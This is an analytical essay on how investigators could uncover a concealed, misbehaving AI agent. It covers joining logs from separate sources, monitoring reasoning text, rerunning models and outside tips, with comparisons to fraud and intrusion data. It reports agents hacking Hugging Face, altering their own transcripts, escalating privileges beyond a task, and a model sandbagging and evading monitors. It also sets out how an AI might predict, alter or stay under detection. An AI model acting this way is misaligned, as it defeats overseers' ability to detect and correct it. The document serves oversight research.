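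This is good evidence that AI systems in early 2026 couldn't reliably foresee and defeat an investigation. But it applies to a large operation and a company that is already looking. A small operation that nobody suspects might last much longer. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", so its findings may already be out of date.

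Another part of the work tested Anthropic's monitoring software. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing the role of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

That matters because each company's most capable model had to write out its reasoning to think through a long series of steps. An AI that tried to work out which records investigators might join would therefore leave a record of its planning. The more joins it considered, the more incriminating text it might write. This protection works only if the operator stores the text and the text is readable and accurately reflects the AI's reasoning. It would disappear if future models could do the same planning without writing it down.

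A safety argument that rests on an AI's incompetence has to be tested again with each new model. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when prompted to, according to a review by METR (2025). METR's 2026 conclusion is narrower, since it rules out only hiding a sizeable operation from an active investigation. The two statements don't measure a trend, because they come from different organizations and answer different questions.

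### What an AI could know in advance

An AI could learn some of what an investigation would draw on from public documents. Software companies publish manuals that explain what their products log, and governments publish rules on how long organizations must keep those logs. An agent that maintains a company's software may also know more about the company's logs than most of the staff do.

Some proposals to improve accountability would reveal still more. If operators published the signed list of channels that Sardianos and colleagues recommend, an AI could learn from it where there would be no record. But they designed their system for an agent that already expects an investigation, so it doesn't depend on keeping the AI ignorant.

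Public information can also mislead an AI. The ExploitGym agents read a published description of how scoring worked, but OpenAI had set up the test differently. Similarly, a retention rule sets only a minimum period. A company may keep its logs longer, copy them into a backup or forget to delete them, so the logs may still exist after an AI has waited for that period to pass.

An AI may be able to change the records as well as predict how they will be used. The July agents altered some of their own transcripts, and a more capable AI might reach the central copies. If it succeeds in changing those, joining the records may reveal nothing, even if the AI didn't foresee the join. But an incomplete change could create a new inconsistency with records the AI can't reach.

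Investigators may become more predictable as they rely more on AI. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search agents' transcripts, and about 5% of those agents were running on the same model. If a model chooses which records to compare, another copy of that model might predict its choices well. None of the evidence from July tests this, but the possibility is a reason to have people or a different company's model choose some of the joins.

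### What investigators gain by going second

Investigators can surprise even an AI that is cleverer than they are by choosing some joins at random, because the AI can't predict a fair draw, however well it understands them. Suppose a company has 190 possible pairs of sources, of which 20 would reveal what its agent did. If a reviewer draws five pairs at random each month, the chance of drawing at least one revealing pair is about 43% in the first month and about 97% over six months.

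A reviewer who draws a revealing pair may still miss the problem. If the reviewer notices it in only one revealing pair in 10, the chance of exposure over a year drops to about 47%. The reviewer also has to spend time ruling out coincidences in the harmless pairs. Still, random checks address the weakness of a standard checklist, and they don't depend on someone already being suspicious.

Investigators may also have records the AI doesn't know about, perhaps from an outside organization like the one whose sandbox logs helped Hugging Face in July. An AI can study how the organization it works in logs activity, but it will usually know less about the logs kept by a supplier, a customer or a website it visits once. It can't estimate how its actions will look in a joined baseline if it has never seen half of the data.

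New methods extend this advantage for as long as the records last. Executives who backdated stock options in the 1990s had little reason to expect that a researcher would compare thousands of grants with share prices. People who posted anonymously years ago couldn't have known how well language models would link their accounts. A capable AI might expect better tools in general, but to pass a particular future test it would have to know what that test will measure. It would also be limited to the abilities it had when it acted, while investigators can use every model released since.

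The AI can respond to this uncertainty by doing less. In the earlier example, an agent that wanted to keep the ceiling on detection at 7 points could add only about 7 extra records in 10,000. To add 71 at the same risk, it would have to spread them over a million records, which would take 100 times as long at the same rate of work. If it didn't know the baseline, it would have to add even fewer to allow for error. Even when nobody catches the AI, the possibility of a later join could reduce the harm it does and give people more time to notice it in another way.

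This delay is much less useful if the AI needs only one action. An AI that needs to copy a single file or approve a single payment doesn't have to keep its average behaviour close to normal over a million records.

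## Comparing record-joining with the other ways an AI could be found out

Whether record-joining is the main forensic threat to a hidden AI depends on how well everything else works. People could also find the AI out in six other ways:

1. A person or another AI reports it.
2. One system raises an alarm without help from any other source.
3. The damage becomes visible, for example when a server stops working.
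4. The AI gives itself away in its reasoning text, or admits what it did.
5. Someone examines the model's internal workings or runs it again.
6. Someone comes across the evidence by chance.

The "main" route could mean the one that catches the most AIs or the one that a careful AI would find hardest to avoid. These may be different routes, since an alarm might catch many clumsy AIs but no careful ones.

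### Suspicion, extent and attribution

Investigators can use joined records to form a first suspicion, establish the extent of what happened, or attribute it to a particular actor. In the earlier example of the company's software agent, the match between file access and release days raised a suspicion. Checking every other release for restricted documents would show the extent of the activity. The provenance graph that led back to the agent's process provided evidence for attributing the activity to the agent.

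A join is much more reliable once something else has narrowed the search. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, one of which is leaking documents, and a test on their joined records flags 90% of guilty agents and 0.1% of innocent ones. If the company tested every agent, it would flag about 10 innocent ones, so a flagged agent would be guilty only about 8% of the time. If an alarm had already narrowed the search to five agents, including the guilty one, a flagged agent would be guilty over 99% of the time.

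Investigators nearly always need more than one record to establish the extent of what an AI did, because an alarm covers only one moment. Within a day of the alert about its package server on 19 July 2026, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories they had used to exchange messages.

Attributing harm to an AI requires joining records mainly when one organization holds the evidence of harm and another holds the transcript. A developer that has the transcript may need nothing else, as Anthropic found when it searched its old test runs.

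### First discovery in cases of fraud and intrusion

There is far more data on how people get caught. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys fraud examiners about people who defrauded their own employers. Its latest *Report to the Nations*, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
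| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Surveillance | 2% |
| Notification by police | 2% |
| Confession | 1% |
| Other | 5% |

Account reconciliation is the only method in the table that always joins records, because it checks one set of accounts against another. The audits, reviews, document examinations and automated monitoring may also have compared sources. Leaving aside the "other" cases, joining records could account for anywhere from 5% of first discoveries, if none of them did, to 43%, the same share as tips, if they all did.

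The fraudsters tried to hide what they were doing in all but 11% of the cases. False documents can defeat a check of the paperwork, but they don't stop a colleague or customer from noticing something odd. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

Frauds uncovered by account reconciliation had lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months for those uncovered by tips. Reconciliation might work faster, or it might tend to catch simpler frauds.

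ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated, and counted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. The figures therefore leave out frauds that nobody could attribute and frauds that nobody discovered, including any that could be found only by joining records that nobody has joined.

The pattern is different for break-ins to computer systems. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives figures from investigations by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. In 2025, the affected organizations found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% the year before. Someone outside told them 34% of the time, and the attackers announced themselves 14% of the time. Attackers who want a ransom have to make contact, but a hidden AI would have no reason to. Excluding the cases where attackers announced themselves,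 the organizations found about 60% of the intrusions and outsiders reported about 40%.

An organization that finds an intrusion itself may have joined several records or just read one alert. Mandiant, which sells security services, advises security teams to correlate events rather than review alerts one at a time, but its advice isn't evidence that most intrusions are already first discovered this way.

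The median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false identities. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that espionage groups and insiders prioritize persistence, unlike criminals who want an immediate effect. Of these groups, the IT workers are most like an AI agent, because their employers have given them access.

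Mandiant also counts only intrusions that someone discovered, so its median makes discovery look faster than it is. If people eventually discover 60 of every 100 intrusions, and half of those 60 within 14 days, they will have found only 30 of the 100 by day 14.

Mandiant's evidence is more favourable to joining records after an intrusion has been discovered. Mandiant warns that an organization with missing logs may be unable to establish the extent of a theft, and may then have to assume the worst and disclose it. An alert or a tip can't show how much was taken.

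### First clues in the AI incidents

The table compares the 2026 incidents, together with the earlier case of ROME, the model that mined cryptocurrency while Alibaba's researchers were training it.

| Incident | First clue | Role of joining |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Firewall alerts | Attribution to the team's own model |
| Hugging Face attack, as Hugging Face saw it | Several signals that its monitoring system had correlated | First suspicion and extent |
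| Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI saw it | An alert about its own package server | Attribution, by matching records with Hugging Face |
| Claude's break-ins at three organizations | A transcript review after the Hugging Face attack | None reported |
| Gemini's break-ins at three companies | A warning from Irregular, the firm that ran the tests | Unknown |
| OpenAI agent's break-in at the Medicare website | A review of old runs after the Hugging Face attack | None reported |

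Joining records raised the first suspicion only in the Hugging Face case, according to the company's own account. It also helped with attribution in that case and in the ROME case.

Only two of the cases in the table, ROME and Hugging Face, came to light without an earlier AI incident prompting a search. The last three all followed from the attack on Hugging Face, so they are not independent discoveries. Firewall alerts exposed ROME and correlated signals exposed the Hugging Face attack, but two cases are far too few to show which method usually exposes an AI first.

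Irregular's warning to Google resembles the tips from vendors in ACFE's survey. No comparable tip seems to have come from an AI. Hundreds of agents used the July message board without joining the attack, but OpenAI's account of how it discovered the attack doesn't mention a report from any agent. Many of those who didn't join may have finished their runs before the attack began. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

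The agents may have had no obvious way to alert a person. Among ACFE's cases, frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organizations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one. Organizations with such channels may be better run in other ways, but the difference is a reason to test whether agents would use a reporting channel. Their reports would need checking, since a misbehaving agent could accuse another to divert attention.

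### What reasoning text can show

Joined records may show that an agent opened a restricted document and that the document later appeared in a public release. They may not show whether the agent published it deliberately or by mistake while building the software. The agent's reasoning text might settle this, and an investigator needs only one source, the transcript, to read it.

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. It did not use them in the tests because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It says its filters for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' output. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews tool calls needing extra permissions flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried.

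The result for the filters is weak evidence because the task in ExploitGym is to hack software. A filter that flags hacking would also have flagged an agent that did the exercise as OpenAI intended. The tool-call reviewer is more relevant because it examines what an agent is about to do.

OpenAI says the system that now reads its models' reasoning during research would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, monitoring that one source would have raised the alarm earlier than any join did. But OpenAI made this claim after it knew what the attack looked like, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

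The team would also have had to act on the alert, which OpenAI's responders had failed to do in June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Reasoning text can also show how widespread a behaviour is. After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions in millions of old runs for similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its tools offered no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to give itself administrator rights and changed the time. It was rewarded for this. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run, which the network logs of a single incident could not have shown.

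Investigators can also ask an AI what it did. An admission may point them to useful records, but a new copy of the model usually has no memory of the earlier run. If investigators show it the records and it confesses, the confession may be only a guess based on those records.

Reasoning text may already be getting less useful for catching an AI. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

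Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they measure ability rather than inclination. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if those flags depended partly on reasoning text, a model whose reasoning text was less incriminating would have received fewer flags without behaving any better.

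Changing a model's design may also affect what investigators can read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication that first reported the design of causing undue alarm. Another OpenAI employee, Tomek Korbak, was more worried about the general trend. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes him as saying that monitoring reasoning text "has no good substitute now".

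Joining records can expose an AI agent even if it never writes down its plan, because it still has to open files, use credentials and send data, and other systems may record those actions. Investigators would therefore rely more on joins if reasoning text became uninformative, but they would also find it harder to choose which records to join and to tell intent from error.

### Running the model again

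A developer can put a stored model back in the same situation with no memory of the first time, which an investigator can't do with a human suspect. The developer can repeat this thousands of times, or change one detail to see whether the behaviour changes too.

The OpenClaw study found that a rerun can't reliably reconstruct what happened in one particular run. Reruns are better for measuring what a model tends to do. OpenAI based one test on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

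Five independent reruns would reveal behaviour that common about 96% of the time. Rarer behaviour takes many more runs to find. The six break-in runs that Anthropic found were about 1 in 23,500 of those it searched. At that rate, an investigator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once.

An investigator who knew which situation to repeat would probably need far fewer runs. Records can help identify it by showing which instructions, files and tools the agent had at the time. These conditions can greatly change how a model acts. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into its infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Someone who reran a model in the wrong setting could easily conclude it was harmless.

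A model might also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Astra's perfect score is encouraging, but OpenAI found that the model can deliberately do badly without being detected, which makes any test result harder to interpret.

Rerunning an agent can answer some questions that records can't. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Logs can't include actions the agent never had the chance to take. METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

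Few investigators have the access needed to examine a model's internal workings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that someone with the model's weights and training data can look for hidden triggers, compare the weights with an earlier version and trace behaviour back to training examples. But they judge, without giving figures, that companies using another firm's model are most often the first to detect an incident, and these companies have logs to join but can't examine the model itself. None of the incidents in the table was discovered through a rerun or an examination of a model's internal workings.

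### The routes a careful AI could avoid

The agents in these incidents set off alarms, disrupted servers and wrote openly about what they were doing. A more careful AI might do none of these, but it would have less control over whether a customer complained, what a supplier's logs recorded or which tests someone later ran on a stored copy of it. If the "main" way to find out an AI is the one it would find hardest to avoid, record-joining is a stronger candidate than it appears from the table of first clues, though outside reports and reruns are candidates too.

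But a careful AI would also remove many of the clues that have led people to join records so far. Without an alert, the records would expose the AI only if people or software joined them routinely, at random or because of someone else's incident. Hugging Face's monitoring system made a routine join, but the intruders it caught had acted conspicuously.
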